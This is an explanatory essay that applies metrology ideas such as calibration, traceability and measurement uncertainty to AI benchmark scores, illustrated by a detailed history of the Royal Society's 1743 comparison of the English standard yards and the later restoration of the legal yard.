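# Reference standards for AI benchmarks, and the comparison of the English yards

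## What do calibration and traceability mean, and what is an AI benchmark made of?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers, buyers and governments use to compare AI models. Each benchmark has its own items (single questions or tasks) and usually its own scale, so 80% on one need not mean the same as 80% on another. Two groups that run the same benchmark on the same model can also get different scores. Metrologists, who study measurement, have long handled such disagreements by picking a reference, comparing every other measure with it, and recording the differences. In 1743 the Royal Society did this with the yards kept at the Exchequer, the Guildhall, the Tower and elsewhere, comparing each with one rod that it took as true. It is hard to tell whether this method would work for benchmark scores, partly because metrologists attach strict conditions to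 it.

### The vocabulary of measurement

The standard definitions come from the International Vocabulary of Metrology, published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM 2012), a body of eight international organisations. It defines the measurand as the quantity that somebody intends to measure. Steel grows by roughly 11.5 millionths of its length per degree Celsius, so a one-metre steel rod is about 35 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) longer at 23 °C than at 20 °C. If the measurand is the rod's length at 20 °C, anyone who measures it at 23 °C has to correct for that difference. If nobody had specified a temperature, "the length of the rod" would cover a range of lengths, and a finer instrument would not help. JCGM uses the term "definitional uncertainty" for the least uncertainty that anyone can achieve in practice when the measurand is defined in a given amount of detail.

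A reference standard is an object, material or procedure with an agreed value, against which people compare other measures. JCGM's examples include both a one-kilogram mass with a standard uncertainty of 3 micrograms and a set of solutions of the hormone cortisol in human serum.

Calibration compares an instrument with a standard in two steps. The first establishes how the instrument's readings relate to the standard's values, including the uncertainties of both. The second uses that relation to convert later readings into results. For example, if a ruler reads 100.02 mm against a block that is 100.00 mm long, the person calibrating it records that it reads 0.02 mm too high at that point, and users subtract 0.02 mm from later readings there. Altering the ruler to remove the error would be adjustment, which the vocabulary distinguishes from calibration.

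Measurement uncertainty describes the spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to the measurand, given what is known about the sources of error. When metrologists express it as a standard deviation, they call it a standard uncertainty. For a bell-shaped distribution, an interval of two standard uncertainties either side of the result has about a 95% chance of containing the true value. Specialists disagree about how to define measurement uncertainty. According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), two thirds of the roughly 450 people who gave an opinion at a webinar in July 2025 liked a new definition, the "doubt" that remains after a measurement, but half of the respondents also wanted more justification for it. The working groups could not agree, and the draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* went to a ballot in April 2026 with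 the old definition.

A measurement result is metrologically traceable when a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference, with each calibration adding to the uncertainty. *Metrological Traceability*, by Possolo, Bruce and Watters, explains the policy of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, and applies the term only to measurement results, not to instruments or laboratories. A workshop that sends its ruler to NIST gets back a calibrated ruler, but the lengths it then measures also depend on how it uses the ruler, the temperature, and whether someone has dropped the ruler since. "Traceable to NIST" makes sense only as shorthand for traceable to, or through, particular standards that NIST maintains.

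Every measured value in the chain also needs a stated uncertainty. A certificate that gives a length without one breaks the chain at that link, no matter how respected the laboratory that signed it. According to *The Critical Role of International Comparisons in Global Metrology System* (Salzenstein, Wu and Pavlyuchenko, 2025), a result reported without an uncertainty has no meaning, because the reader cannot tell whether the thing measured meets its specification.

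Traceability puts no limit on the size of a measurement's uncertainty. A distance known only to the nearest kilometre could be traceable but too imprecise for a carpenter to use. Under NIST's policy, the provider of a result is therefore responsible for supporting the claim of traceability, and the user is responsible for judging whether the claim holds and whether the uncertainty is small enough for the job.

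### From a workshop ruler to the metre

A modern chain for length can be short. The workshop compares its ruler with gauge blocks, which are small blocks of steel or ceramic with two very flat, parallel faces a known distance apart. A calibration laboratory measures the blocks by optical interferometry, using the wavelength of laser light as a ruler. The laser's wavelength is traceable to the definition of the metre, the distance that light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. Salzenstein and colleagues describe international comparisons in which national laboratories check one another's gauge-block calibrations and laser wavelengths.

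Take some illustrative standard uncertainties, which are kind to the ruler: 0.1 micrometres for the laser measurement, 0.5 for the gauge blocks and 5 for the ruler. If the errors in the three links are independent, one is as likely to offset another as to add to it, and simple addition (5.6 micrometres) would overstate the total. The squares add instead, a rule known as combining in quadrature:

u = √(5² + 0.5² + 0.1²) = √(25 + 0.25 + 0.01) = √25.26 ≈ 5.03 micrometres

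The uncertainty grows at each step down the chain, from 0.1 at the laser to 0.51 at the blocks and 5.03 at the ruler. The ruler accounts for 99% of the sum under the root. With a perfect laser and perfect blocks, the total would fall only to 5.00, whereas a ruler twice as good would reduce it to about 2.55. A workshop that wants better measurements should therefore buy a better ruler rather than a better laser. The same arithmetic would apply to any chain built for benchmarks, where a superb reference test would do little to improve the results if the way people ran their own tests scattered the scores by several points.

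Quadrature assumes that the errors are unrelated. If the ruler and the blocks are both steel, a warm room lengthens them by the same proportion, and most of that error cancels when the workshop compares them. Shared errors matter for benchmarks too.

### What produces a benchmark score

These definitions are not limited to physical objects. The definition of measurement that Possolo and colleagues take from NIST's quality manual explicitly includes virtual ones. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice, calls benchmark evaluations "a common measurement instrument", but says that consistent practices for them are only beginning to emerge.

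In the ruler comparison, the model is the object being measured and everything else is the instrument. The instrument includes a set of items, which might be multiple-choice physics questions or faults to repair in a piece of software. Each item has an entry in an answer key, which can be a letter, a number, a reference answer, or a set of automatic checks that a repaired program has to pass. A program puts the item's text in a prompt and sends it to the model. The model writes a response up to a length limit (the token budget), usually with a degree of randomness that the evaluator sets in advance. A grader then compares the response with the key and gives it a mark, often 1 or 0. An aggregation rule, most often a plain average, combines the marks into one score.

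The evaluation setup is everything in this process, apart from the items, that affects the score: prompts, software, tools, token budget, sampling settings and grader. For tests of models working as agents, which take many steps and use tools, the international evaluation network NAAIMES (2026) names further considerations: the reliability of the agent, the design of its scaffolding (the software that lets a model act) and the configuration of the sandbox in which it runs. A score therefore describes a model under a particular setup, and a report that gives only the model's name and a percentage leaves out much of the measuring system.

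The grader is an awkward part of the instrument. A correct answer can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing are language models, the same kind of system being tested. Evaluators can avoid this problem by using multiple-choice questions, but these test something narrower.

A benchmark's final score is usually a count, such as 63 correct answers out of 100. Possolo and colleagues discuss a count of the same size, of neutrophils among 100 white blood cells. Counting needs two standards. One is the sequence of whole numbers, which causes no trouble. The other defines what qualifies as a neutrophil, and because neutrophils vary, it may have to be a collection of images with descriptions. This second standard lies outside the International System of Units (SI), so the count has to be traceable to some other reference. Likewise,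 a benchmark score has to be traceable to the answer key and the grader, which determine what counts as correct, since tracing 63 to the number one would be trivial.

The uncertainty of the 63 depends on the measurand, which evaluators often leave vague. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026, on statistical models for AI evaluation, distinguishes two candidates. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Suppose the model gives the same 63 right answers on every run. Then 63% has no sampling uncertainty as a measure of benchmark accuracy under that setup. As an estimate of generalized accuracy, it has a standard uncertainty of √(0.63 × 0.37 / 100), or about 4.8 percentage points, if the items are a random draw from the wider population.

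Another model that scores 68% has certainly done better on this test, but it is much less clear that it is better at questions of this kind. However, both models answered the same items, so luck in the choice of items affects both, and the gap between their scores is more certain than their separate uncertainties would suggest. NIST's analysis included results from 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Some pairs of those models may also differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

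The aggregation rule can also hide differences in how models perform. In the same work, a set of models averaged roughly 83% on both a group of word problems about simple tables and a group of questions about whether an argument is logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent when they were asked the same question again, but their performance varied more from one question to the next. NIST found this pattern, which the two averages don't show, with a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model, much as item response theory does in educational testing.

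Many readers of a benchmark score want to know whether the model reasons well or is safe, rather than either of these accuracies, and definitional uncertainty is large for those questions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes safety scores as proxies of proxies, because designers first turn an abstract idea of safety into scenarios or prompts and then reduce the model's responses to numbers. Only 38% of the safety benchmarks in that review explicitly based their definitions or proxies on an established framework, external regulation or societal standard. Without such a basis, two careful teams could measure different things under the name "safety", just as two people could measure the rod at different temperatures without recording them.

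A scale that only ranks things would not by itself rule out traceability. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness, and the difference between 3 and 4 has no fixed size. Possolo and colleagues still accept that a hardness value can be traceable, through scratch tests against ten reference minerals from talc to diamond. Traceability requires a reference that the relevant community recognises.

### Two meanings of calibration

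Machine-learning researchers already use "calibration" to mean something else. They call a model calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it marks as 70% certain are correct. In metrology, calibration means comparing an instrument, here the benchmark, with a reference standard, and only this sense is relevant to whether two tests agree. Neither kind of calibration implies the other. For example, a model's confidence can match its accuracy on a benchmark that nobody has ever compared with a standard.

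### The conditions a score would have to meet

NIST's guidance lists six elements common to all valid claims of traceability. The table sets each beside the workshop ruler and a benchmark score.

| Condition | Length read from a ruler | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined property | Length of the part at 20 °C | Accuracy on these items, or on a stated wider population, under a stated setup |
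| A complete description of the measuring system | The ruler and the method of reading it | Items, answer key, evaluation setup and aggregation rule |
| A value with a documented uncertainty | 100.000 mm, standard uncertainty 0.005 mm | A percentage, with an uncertainty suited to the chosen property |
| A complete specification of the reference at the time of comparison | Named gauge blocks, with certificate and date | A named reference test or reference model, with version and date |
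| Checks on the measuring system at all relevant times | Regular checks for wear and damage | Regular checks that software, grader and items work as before |
| Checks on the reference at the time of comparison | Evidence that the blocks had not changed | Evidence that the reference had not changed and its answers had not leaked |

A reader can check whether a published score is traceable by looking for a document that satisfies each of the six conditions. If any one is missing, the claim fails. An evaluator could meet the conditions on definition and description largely by writing things down, and could use statistics to estimate at least part of the uncertainty. The conditions that involve a reference look much harder to meet. NIST reference materials have an expiry date, after which it is improper to base a traceability claim on them, and we can't assume that a set of test questions stays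 valid any longer than a chemical solution does. Which of the six conditions could a benchmark score meet, and what would take the place of the gauge blocks?

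## What did the Royal Society's comparison of yards in 1743 find?

The people who compared the English yards in 1743 agreed to treat a brass rod from the reign of Elizabeth I, with dented ends, as exactly one yard long. Measured against it, the yard at the Guildhall, London's city hall, was about a millimetre too long, and the yard of the Clockmakers' Company, the clockmakers' guild, was about half a millimetre too short. Both yards carried the seal of the Exchequer, the royal treasury, which kept the rod.

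The comparison grew out of a smaller project by members of the Royal Society in London and the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris, who wanted to relate English measures to French ones so that they could compare the results of their experiments. *An Account of the Proportions of the English and French Measures*, read to the Society in November 1742, describes the work. George Graham, a London clockmaker and Fellow of the Society, bought two brass rods about 42 inches long from the instrument-maker Jonathan Sisson. On each he marked three English feet, copied from a yard kept in the Tower of London. The rods went to Paris, where two academicians added the length of half a toise (three French feet), and one rod came back. Each body then had a rod marked with both lengths, and the Society found that the half-toise contained 38.355 English inches.

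Some gentlemen then asked how well this new yard agreed with the original at the Exchequer and with the other yards in public use. Graham made the comparison, and the Society heard the results on 16 June 1743. It published them in its journal, the *Philosophical Transactions*, as *An Account of a Comparison Lately Made by Some Gentlemen*.

The Society said it had wanted two measures that agreed with each other and were close enough to those in common use, and had never meant to determine the legal length of the yard. Acts of Parliament described a yard as three feet or 36 inches, which gives the proportions but no length. For the comparison, the Society therefore assumed that the Exchequer's Elizabethan rod was correct, and recorded how much longer or shorter each of the others was.

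### Rods, beds and marks

Graham examined the Exchequer standards on Friday 22 April. The Society's president and six others watched him: the Earl of Macclesfield, Lord Charles Cavendish, John Hadley (the inventor of the octant), the mathematician William Jones, Peter Daval, and Cromwell Mortimer, one of the Society's secretaries. The following Wednesday the same group, without Daval, went to the Guildhall, the Tower, and Founders' Hall, where they checked weights. On Saturday 7 May they met at the president's house to compare notes and measure the Clockmakers' yard, which Graham had arranged to have there. Everyone's notes agreed, which makes a copying mistake unlikely. The agreement is no evidence that the instruments were right, because everyone had watched the same ones.

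The standards represented a yard in different ways, and Graham brought a different beam compass for each. A beam compass is a long bar with two contacts whose separation the user can adjust. The Exchequer yard was the full length of a square rod, so Graham measured it between two parallel cheeks, like the jaws of a caliper. The Guildhall yard was the length of a hollow bed, cut into the edge of a thick brass bar to hold a yard-long rod, and for this he used a compass with rounded ends. On the Tower's rod and the Society's own, the yard was the distance between marks on a flat surface, which required a compass with fine points. The Clockmakers' yard was the distance between two upright pins, filed to size, on an eight-sided rod.

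Before measuring the Exchequer rod, the party had to define its length, which would now be called the measurand. The rod's ends were not flat and parallel, possibly because whoever stamped Elizabeth's crowned E near each end had damaged them, so a measurement would depend on which parts of the ends the compass touched. The party chose the greatest length, the distance between two parallel planes touching the rod at both ends.

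### The differences

Most of the figures below are Graham's. Those for the Society's own yard and for an old Exchequer rod thought to date from Henry VII's reign come from Sir George Shuckburgh Evelyn's *An Account of Some Endeavours to Ascertain a Standard of Weight and Measure* (1798). Shuckburgh Evelyn measured several of the same objects with microscopes half a century later. Graham, too, had found the Society's yard longer than the Elizabethan rod and Henry VII's rod shorter.

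| Standard | Form of the yard | Difference from the Exchequer rod (inches) | In millimetres | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guildhall, greatest length | Hollow bed | +0.0434 | +1.10 | Graham |
| Guildhall, least length | Hollow bed | +0.0396 | +1.01 | Graham |
| Tower of London | Marks on a rod | +0.0111 (1/90) | +0.28 | Graham |
| Exchequer's own bed, greatest length | Hollow bed | +0.0102 | +0.26 | Graham |
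| Royal Society | Marks on a rod | +0.0080 | +0.20 | Shuckburgh Evelyn |
| Exchequer rod of Elizabeth I | End to end | 0 | 0 | Taken as true |
| Clockmakers' Company | Space between pins | −0.0210 (1/47.62) | −0.53 | Graham |
| Exchequer rod of Henry VII | Roughly divided rod | −0.027 | −0.69 | Shuckburgh Evelyn |

The Guildhall yard, at its greatest length, was 0.0434 + 0.0210 = 0.0644 inches longer than the Clockmakers' yard, or about 1 part in 560. Two pieces of cloth, each measured as 100 yards but by different standards, would differ by about 6.4 inches.

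That gap does not depend on which rod the Society chose as its reference. If it had chosen the Tower yard instead, every figure in the table would be 0.0111 lower, which would put the Guildhall at +0.0323 and the Clockmakers at −0.0321, still 0.0644 apart. The choice of reference affects which yards we call wrong and by how much, but not the difference between any two of them. A comparison of this kind is therefore useful even when nobody has the authority to say which standard is right.

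### What Graham could read and what he could repeat

A fine screw adjusted the length of each compass. One full turn moved the contact by 1/40 inch. A pointer on a small dial divided the turn into 20 parts, and a careful reader could judge a tenth of a part by eye. The smallest change that anyone could read was therefore:

1/40 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1/8000 inch (about 3 micrometres)

Graham asked the Society to point out that his measurements were not accurate to a tenth of a division. The hand cannot judge so finely how much a rod shakes between the cheeks, and even with a magnifying glass the eye cannot place a compass point on a mark that accurately. When he repeated a measurement in similar conditions, his results agreed to about 1/1600 inch (16 micrometres), which is five times coarser. The Society printed the readings unrounded, to a tenth of a division, but put his warning before them.

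Metrologists now call the smallest change that can be read on an instrument its resolution, and the agreement between repeated measurements its repeatability. Readers of benchmark results can easily confuse the two. A leaderboard can list scores to a hundredth of a percentage point, but those decimals mean little if a second run of the same model would score a whole point higher or lower.

The difference between the Guildhall and Clockmakers' yards is about 103 times the 1/1600 inch to which Graham could repeat a measurement. He compared the two yards indirectly, in five steps. He measured the Exchequer rod and the Guildhall bed. Because he compared the Clockmakers' yard with a copy of the rod's length that he had added to the middle line of the Society's bar, he also had to lay down the copy, read it, and measure the space between the pins. Errors of 1/1600 inch at all five steps, always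 in the direction that widened the gap, would have added up to 0.0031 inches, about a twentieth of the difference he found.

Temperature is a more serious worry, because the party visited the Exchequer and the Guildhall five days apart. The Society knew that metal expands with heat but ignored the effect because all the standards were brass, the differences were small, and the weather had not changed much. Wurtele, in *Standard Measures of United States, Great Britain, and France* (1882), lists six estimates of the expansion of brass, from 0.00034 to 0.00038 inches per yard per degree Fahrenheit. At those rates, an uncancelled temperature difference of 10 °F would have shifted a result by about 0.0036 inches, nearly six times the margin within which Graham could repeat a measurement. The last digits may therefore be unreliable, but it would take a difference of more than 110 °F to explain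 the Guildhall's excess.

Repeating a measurement cannot reveal an error that is the same every time. If Graham's rounded-end compass had disagreed with his parallel cheeks by a fixed amount, both Guildhall figures would be wrong by that amount. The scale-maker Samuel Read, who compared the Exchequer's weights for the same party, guarded against this kind of error. He weighed one set of weights against another, exchanged the two sets, then exchanged the pans of the balance where he could, and took the average. This largely cancelled any inequality between the two sides of the balance. (The Exchequer's avoirdupois weights still implied pounds ranging from 6,998.35 to 7,002 grains, a spread of about 1 part in 1,900.) The Society described no equivalent precaution for the yards, so the best evidence on fixed errors in Graham's lengths comes from later measurements.

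### The seals

The Guildhall bar, the Tower rod and the Clockmakers' yard all bore the Exchequer's seal. The Exchequer delivered the Clockmakers' yard under a formal deed on 4 September 1671, and Shuckburgh Evelyn dates the Guildhall bar to about 1660. The Exchequer had therefore approved these two yards probably within a dozen years of each other, yet they differed by more than a millimetre and a half when Graham measured them.

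The office's method of checking probably did not help. Its officers fitted the yards that people brought for sealing into a bed of their own, which measured up to 0.0102 inches longer than the rod it was supposed to match. A rod that is too long will not go into a bed, but one that is slightly too short drops in and shakes, and someone has to decide how much shaking to allow. This could let short rods through, though it is harder to see how it would produce a bed as long as the Guildhall's. A hollow bed or a pair of pins could not go into the Exchequer's bed, so their makers presumably worked from another rod, which added a step to the copying.

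Wear could explain part of the disagreement, since these standards had been in use for decades. Rods pushed repeatedly into a bed wear away its ends and lengthen it, so the Guildhall bed may have been closer to the correct length when it was new. The same wear would have widened the space between the Clockmakers' pins. That yard was still too short in 1743, so it was probably at least as short when the Exchequer issued it, unless someone had since knocked the pins inward.

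Another sealed yard survives from the same period. The Science Museum Group's *Tower of London Standard Yard Rod* is an eight-sided brass rod, different from the one Graham measured at the Tower. According to its inscription, John Reynols examined and sealed it there on 30 April 1659. Someone later added the words "Imperial Yard". The rod is now 0.024 inches short of a yard, and wear may account for some of the difference.

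In all these cases the seal showed that an official had accepted the measure, but not how large its error might be, so it could not have served as a link in a traceable chain. The Society's table of differences was more useful to anyone using one of these yards, because someone who knows that the Guildhall bed is 0.04 inches too long can correct for the excess.

### One bed with two lengths

Graham gave two figures for the Guildhall yard because its bed, like the Exchequer rod, had uneven ends. The greatest length is the longest distance from one end of the hollow to the other. The least length is close to that of a square rod that would fit snugly. The two differ by 0.0038 inches, six times the margin within which Graham could repeat a measurement. Either could reasonably be called the length of the yard, because the Guildhall had no rod to go with the bed and show which length its makers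 had intended.

The problem was worse for the ell, a cloth measure generally taken to be 45 inches. The Guildhall's ell bed, cut into another edge of the same bar, exceeded 45 Exchequer inches by 0.0444 inches at its longest and 0.0258 at its shortest. The difference of nearly 0.019 inches is about 30 times the repeatable amount. Only an agreed definition could have reduced this definitional uncertainty.

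The two beds on the sealed bar did not agree with each other either. An ell should be a yard and a quarter, so four-fifths of the ell bed should equal the yard bed. Using the least lengths, four-fifths of the ell bed is 0.0207 inches too long for a yard, while the yard bed is 0.0396 inches too long.

Shuckburgh Evelyn ran into a similar difficulty with the Exchequer's Elizabethan rod. It measured 35.993 inches from end to end on his own scale. The rod also had crude marks for the half-yard, quarter-yard and smaller parts, some of them badly out of place. The half-yard measured 18.063 inches, which implies a yard of 36.126. His summary table gives the average of the yards implied by the whole rod and its parts, 36.015 inches, and lists the Tower yard as 36.004. By these entries the Tower yard was 0.011 inches shorter than the Exchequer's, whereas Graham found it 0.011 inches longer. Both men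 could be right, because the two figures for the Exchequer yard describe different quantities.

Benchmark scores can differ for the same reason. If one group counts responses that hit the length limit as wrong and another leaves them out of the average, they will report different accuracies for the same model on the same items.

### The figures checked half a century later

Shuckburgh Evelyn used a brass scale divided by the instrument-maker Edward Troughton, and micrometer microscopes that showed differences of about a ten-thousandth of an inch. Airy writes in *Account of the Construction of the New National Standard of Length* (1857) that this was apparently the first genuine optical comparison of standards. Shuckburgh Evelyn's method was so different from Graham's that the two men were unlikely to share instrumental errors.

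Graham's copy of the Exchequer length on the Society's bar closely matched the original rod. The rod measured 35.993 inches and the copy 35.9933. The rod's figure is rounded to a thousandth of an inch, so the agreement may be partly luck, but it suggests that Graham transferred the length from the ends of the rod to marks on a flat bar with an error of no more than about a thousandth of an inch.

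The French measure on the bar gives a second test. On Troughton's scale the half-toise was 38.3561 inches and the Society's yard, the one copied from the Tower, was 36.0013. In inches of the Society's yard, the half-toise was therefore:

38.3561 × 36 / 36.0013 ≈ 38.3547

The Society had published 38.355 in 1742, which is the same to the nearest thousandth.

The Tower yard fits less well. Graham found it 0.0111 inches longer than the Exchequer rod, but the copy he had taken from it a year earlier was only 0.0080 inches longer than the Exchequer length on the same bar. The original and the copy therefore seem to differ by about 0.003 inches, five times what he said he could repeat. Error in the later measurement of the copy probably does not explain all of this difference. Kater, in *An Account of the Comparison of Various British Standards of Linear Measure* (1821), found the Society's yard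 about 0.0014 inches longer than Shuckburgh Evelyn's scale, close to the earlier figure of 0.0013. But Airy reports that small bumps in a table could bend a bar enough to shift the distance between its marks by more than a thousandth of an inch, and neither Graham nor Shuckburgh Evelyn allowed for that. The 0.003-inch difference is perhaps a fairer guide to the accuracy of the 1743 figures than Graham's 1/1600.

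Graham and Shuckburgh Evelyn disagreed about the length of the Exchequer's ell rod. Graham found it longer than 45 Exchequer inches. Shuckburgh Evelyn measured it at 44.964 inches on his scale, where 45 Exchequer inches would be 44.991, so by his figures it was about 0.027 inches too short. Damage to the rod in the intervening years could explain the difference, as could a mistake by either man. The disagreement is a reason not to assume that Graham's party got everything right.

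In the comparison of 1798, Shuckburgh Evelyn lists the Guildhall yard as 36.032 inches and the Clockmakers' as 35.972, but nobody had remeasured either yard. He explains in a footnote that he took these entries, and the Tower's, from Graham. He applied Graham's differences to his own length for the Exchequer rod, so the entries are bound to agree with Graham.

A table of 1802 is better read as a copy of Shuckburgh Evelyn's figures than as further confirmation. Wurtele credits it to Pictet, of Geneva, who is supposed to have compared the English standards using a scale by Troughton. But its figures for six standards match Shuckburgh Evelyn's to the last digit, including the 36.004 for the Tower yard that goes back to Graham. Two people measuring independently to a hundred-thousandth of an inch would almost certainly have differed somewhere.

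The largest disagreement of 1743 therefore rests on Graham's measurements alone, but it is still hard to dismiss. If the Guildhall and Clockmakers' yards were really the same length, his error was about 20 times the discrepancy in his Tower figures. The rod of 1659 is also independent evidence that an officially sealed yard could end up wrong by more than half a millimetre.

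## How did one yard become the legal standard, and how was it restored after it was destroyed?

The Royal Society's comparison had no legal force. In 1824, 81 years after Graham's comparison, an Act of Parliament made a brass bar the legal standard yard. Parliament chose this bar, which the instrument-maker John Bird had made in 1760, over the Exchequer rod that Graham's party had taken as true. In 1834 a fire ruined the bar, and the method that Parliament had set for replacing it proved unsound.

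### Bird's bars

In a letter of April 1758, *The Commons committee enquiring into the state of the weights and measures*, Lord Carysfort asked the Society for its measures of length. Bird made a bar for the House of Commons that year and a second in 1760, each with a yard marked by two dots on gold pins. A second committee produced the House of Commons' *A report from the Committee* (1759). According to *The Yard*, a later popular history, this committee wanted a duplicate of the first bar to keep in a public office.

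The source of Bird's length is uncertain. The astronomer Richard Sheepshanks, who later had to reconstruct the yard, believed that Bird had copied it from one of his own scales, which was about 0.001 inches shorter than the yard Graham took from the Tower in 1742. If so, the legal yard derives from the Tower's standard by way of the Society's bar. The Exchequer's Elizabethan rod was shorter than Bird's yard by about 0.007 inches according to Shuckburgh Evelyn's measurements, and 0.010 inches according to Sheepshanks's.

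Bills to give the new measures legal force did not pass. *The Yard* dates them to 1765. A government commission whose report Airy reprints put the bill in 1760 and blamed its failure on the pressure of business after the death of George II. But the clause the commissioners quoted would have sent the yard to the Exchequer by 9 September 1765, which fits the later date better. Because no bill passed, the 1760 bar stayed with the Clerk of the House of Commons, and it was still there when the building burned.

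Committees of 1790 and 1814 achieved almost nothing. In March 1818, according to Hansard, Sir George Clerk complained that his bill for uniform weights and measures had passed the Commons two years earlier but failed in the Lords. The government had then promised a commission to choose a standard, but he understood that the commission still did not exist.

### Why the commissioners changed their choice

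The commissioners first recommended a scale that had belonged to General William Roy, because they believed it was the basis of the national survey. Surveyors had measured a base line on Hounslow Heath twice, first with glass rods whose lengths were taken from Roy's scale, and then with a steel chain whose length was taken from a scale by the instrument-maker Jesse Ramsden. Both scales had supposedly matched the Royal Society's yard exactly, and the two measurements differed by only about 2¾ inches.

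Ramsden's scale had since disappeared, but a 21-foot iron bar that he had marked from it survived. Kater compared this bar with Roy's scale for the commissioners and found that 40 inches on the bar were about 0.0018 inches longer than 40 inches on the scale. Over a base of roughly five miles, that difference should have produced a disagreement of more than a foot, so other errors must have offset most of it. Sheepshanks later objected that, despite what Roy and Ramsden had said, nobody could establish exact agreement between two scales with a beam compass.

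In June 1820 Kater laid five standards side by side and compared them through microscopes. He asked the chemist William Hyde Wollaston to take some of the measurements, so that the results would not depend on his word alone. The table gives Kater's figures as differences from Bird's 1760 bar and includes Ramsden's bar.

| Standard | Difference from the 1760 bar (inches per yard) |
|---|---|
| Colonel Lambton's, used to survey India | −0.00066 |
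| Shuckburgh Evelyn's scale | −0.00002 |
| Bird's bar of 1760 | 0 |
| General Roy's scale | +0.00088 |
| Royal Society's yard, from the Tower | +0.00135 |
| Ramsden's bar, used to survey Britain | +0.00249 |

The commissioners then switched to Bird's bar. Its workmanship was unimpressive, with very large dots, but it agreed almost perfectly with Shuckburgh Evelyn's scale. Kater had already compared that scale with the metre, and scientists in Geneva had a facsimile of it. Existing conversions between English and Continental measures could therefore stay as they were, whereas adopting Ramsden's bar would have shifted them all by about 70 parts in a million.

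The national survey now had to be corrected instead. Its figure for the length of a degree of latitude in England rose from 60,820 to about 60,824¼ fathoms, a change of about 25 feet. If one AI benchmark is chosen as the reference test, old results from the others could be corrected in the same way, provided somebody has measured how they differ from it.

### The pendulum clause

The Act of 1824 defined the yard as the distance between the centres of the two points on Bird's bar, with the brass at 62 °F. It did not specify how to support the bar, which later caused trouble.

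Parliament also wanted a way to recover the yard if anything happened to the bar, and turned to an idea that Christopher Wren and others had proposed around 1670. A seconds pendulum takes one second to swing from one side to the other. For small swings, the length L of an ideal pendulum depends only on the strength of gravity, g, and the time t of one swing:

L = g × t² / π²

A pendulum that beats seconds at a given place always has the same length if gravity there does not change. Kater had measured this length in London, and the Act stated that its ratio to the yard was 39.1393 to 36 for a pendulum in a vacuum at sea level. To restore a lost yard, someone would measure a seconds pendulum again and take 36/39.1393 of its length, or about 92%.

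But Kater had swung his pendulum in air, in a house in Portland Place, and calculated what it would have done in a vacuum. He assumed that air affects a pendulum only by buoyancy, which supports a little of its weight and so slows the swing. The German astronomer Friedrich Bessel discovered that the correction had to be much larger, because a moving pendulum also drags some air with it, which adds to the moving mass without adding to the driving force. Francis Baily did further experiments with pendulums of many shapes and materials, both in air and in a vacuum, according to the Royal Astronomical Society's history. For British pendulums, the correction should have been about 1.655 times Kater's.

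The size of the resulting error is easy to estimate. If air has about 1/7,000 of the density of brass, the figures are roughly:

Kater's correction: 39.1393 / 7,000 ≈ 0.0056 inches

Correction needed: 0.0056 × 1.655 ≈ 0.0093 inches

Error in the pendulum's length: 0.0093 − 0.0056 = 0.0037 inches

Error in the yard: 0.0037 × 36 / 39.1393 ≈ 0.0034 inches

By itself, this mistake would have made a restored yard about 0.0034 inches too long, nearly four times the difference between Roy's scale and Bird's bar. Anyone who repeated Kater's mistake along with his experiment would have come closer to the original, because the repeated error would have cancelled his. But the Act called for the length in a true vacuum, so anyone who calculated that correctly would have made a less accurate yard.

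Besides the air correction, critics doubted Kater's adjustment to sea level, his figure for the pendulum's density, and the agate planes on which it swung. He had also measured the pendulum's length against Shuckburgh Evelyn's scale rather than Bird's bar, which added another uncertain comparison. Although gravity may well have been constant, the ratio in the Act was measured and therefore subject to error.

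### Copies instead of a constant

The Houses of Parliament burned on 16 October 1834. Searchers recovered Bird's bar, but the heat had melted out the gold pin that marked one end of the yard. In 1838 the Chancellor of the Exchequer asked a commission of scientists under Airy, the Astronomer Royal, to advise on a replacement.

In December 1841 the commissioners recommended that Parliament repeal the pendulum clause and define the yard by a piece of metal alone. They argued that carefully compared copies would allow a lost standard to be restored "more securely than by reference to any experiments referring to natural constants". *The Yard* comments that a less scientific body would probably have followed the law as it stood.

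This judgement about accuracy was reasonable on the evidence of 1841. Several bars existed that people had compared directly with the lost one, and their lengths needed no obvious correction of a few thousandths of an inch. However, the commissioners thought that these bars would restore the old length "without sensible error", which proved too optimistic.

### What went wrong with the witnesses

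The work began in 1843 under Baily, who first looked for a better material. He hung weights on bars of several alloys until they bent or snapped, and dropped some of them five feet onto a stone pavement. One tough alloy bent permanently by more than four inches. Baily preferred a more brittle bronze, of 16 parts copper to 2½ of tin and 1 of zinc, because it sprang back until it broke. That makes sense for a standard, since a break is obvious but a slight bend could go unnoticed for years.

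He then tested how the support affected a bar's length. Placing wires about 1/75 inch thick under its ends changed the distance between two lines on its upper surface by 0.0007 inches. For lines cut at half the bar's depth, the change was only about 0.0001 inches. When a bar bends, one face stretches and the opposite face shrinks, but the layer halfway between them keeps nearly the same length. The new standards therefore carried their lines on gold pins at the bottom of two wells, each half an inch deep in a bar one inch thick.

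Airy worked out where to put the supports so that bending would not change the measured length even at the surface. With n supports that push up equally, the spacing should be:

spacing = length of bar / √(n² − 1)

Eight rollers supporting a 38-inch bar need to be 38/√63, or about 4.8, inches apart. Nobody could apply this remedy to the old comparisons with the lost yard, when people had usually laid the bars on a table.

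Temperature was an equally serious problem. A bronze yard lengthens by about 0.00034 inches per degree Fahrenheit. The thermometers for two iron bars from the Ordnance Survey, the national mapping agency, gave readings a whole degree apart even though they were in the same box, and nobody knew whether either was right.

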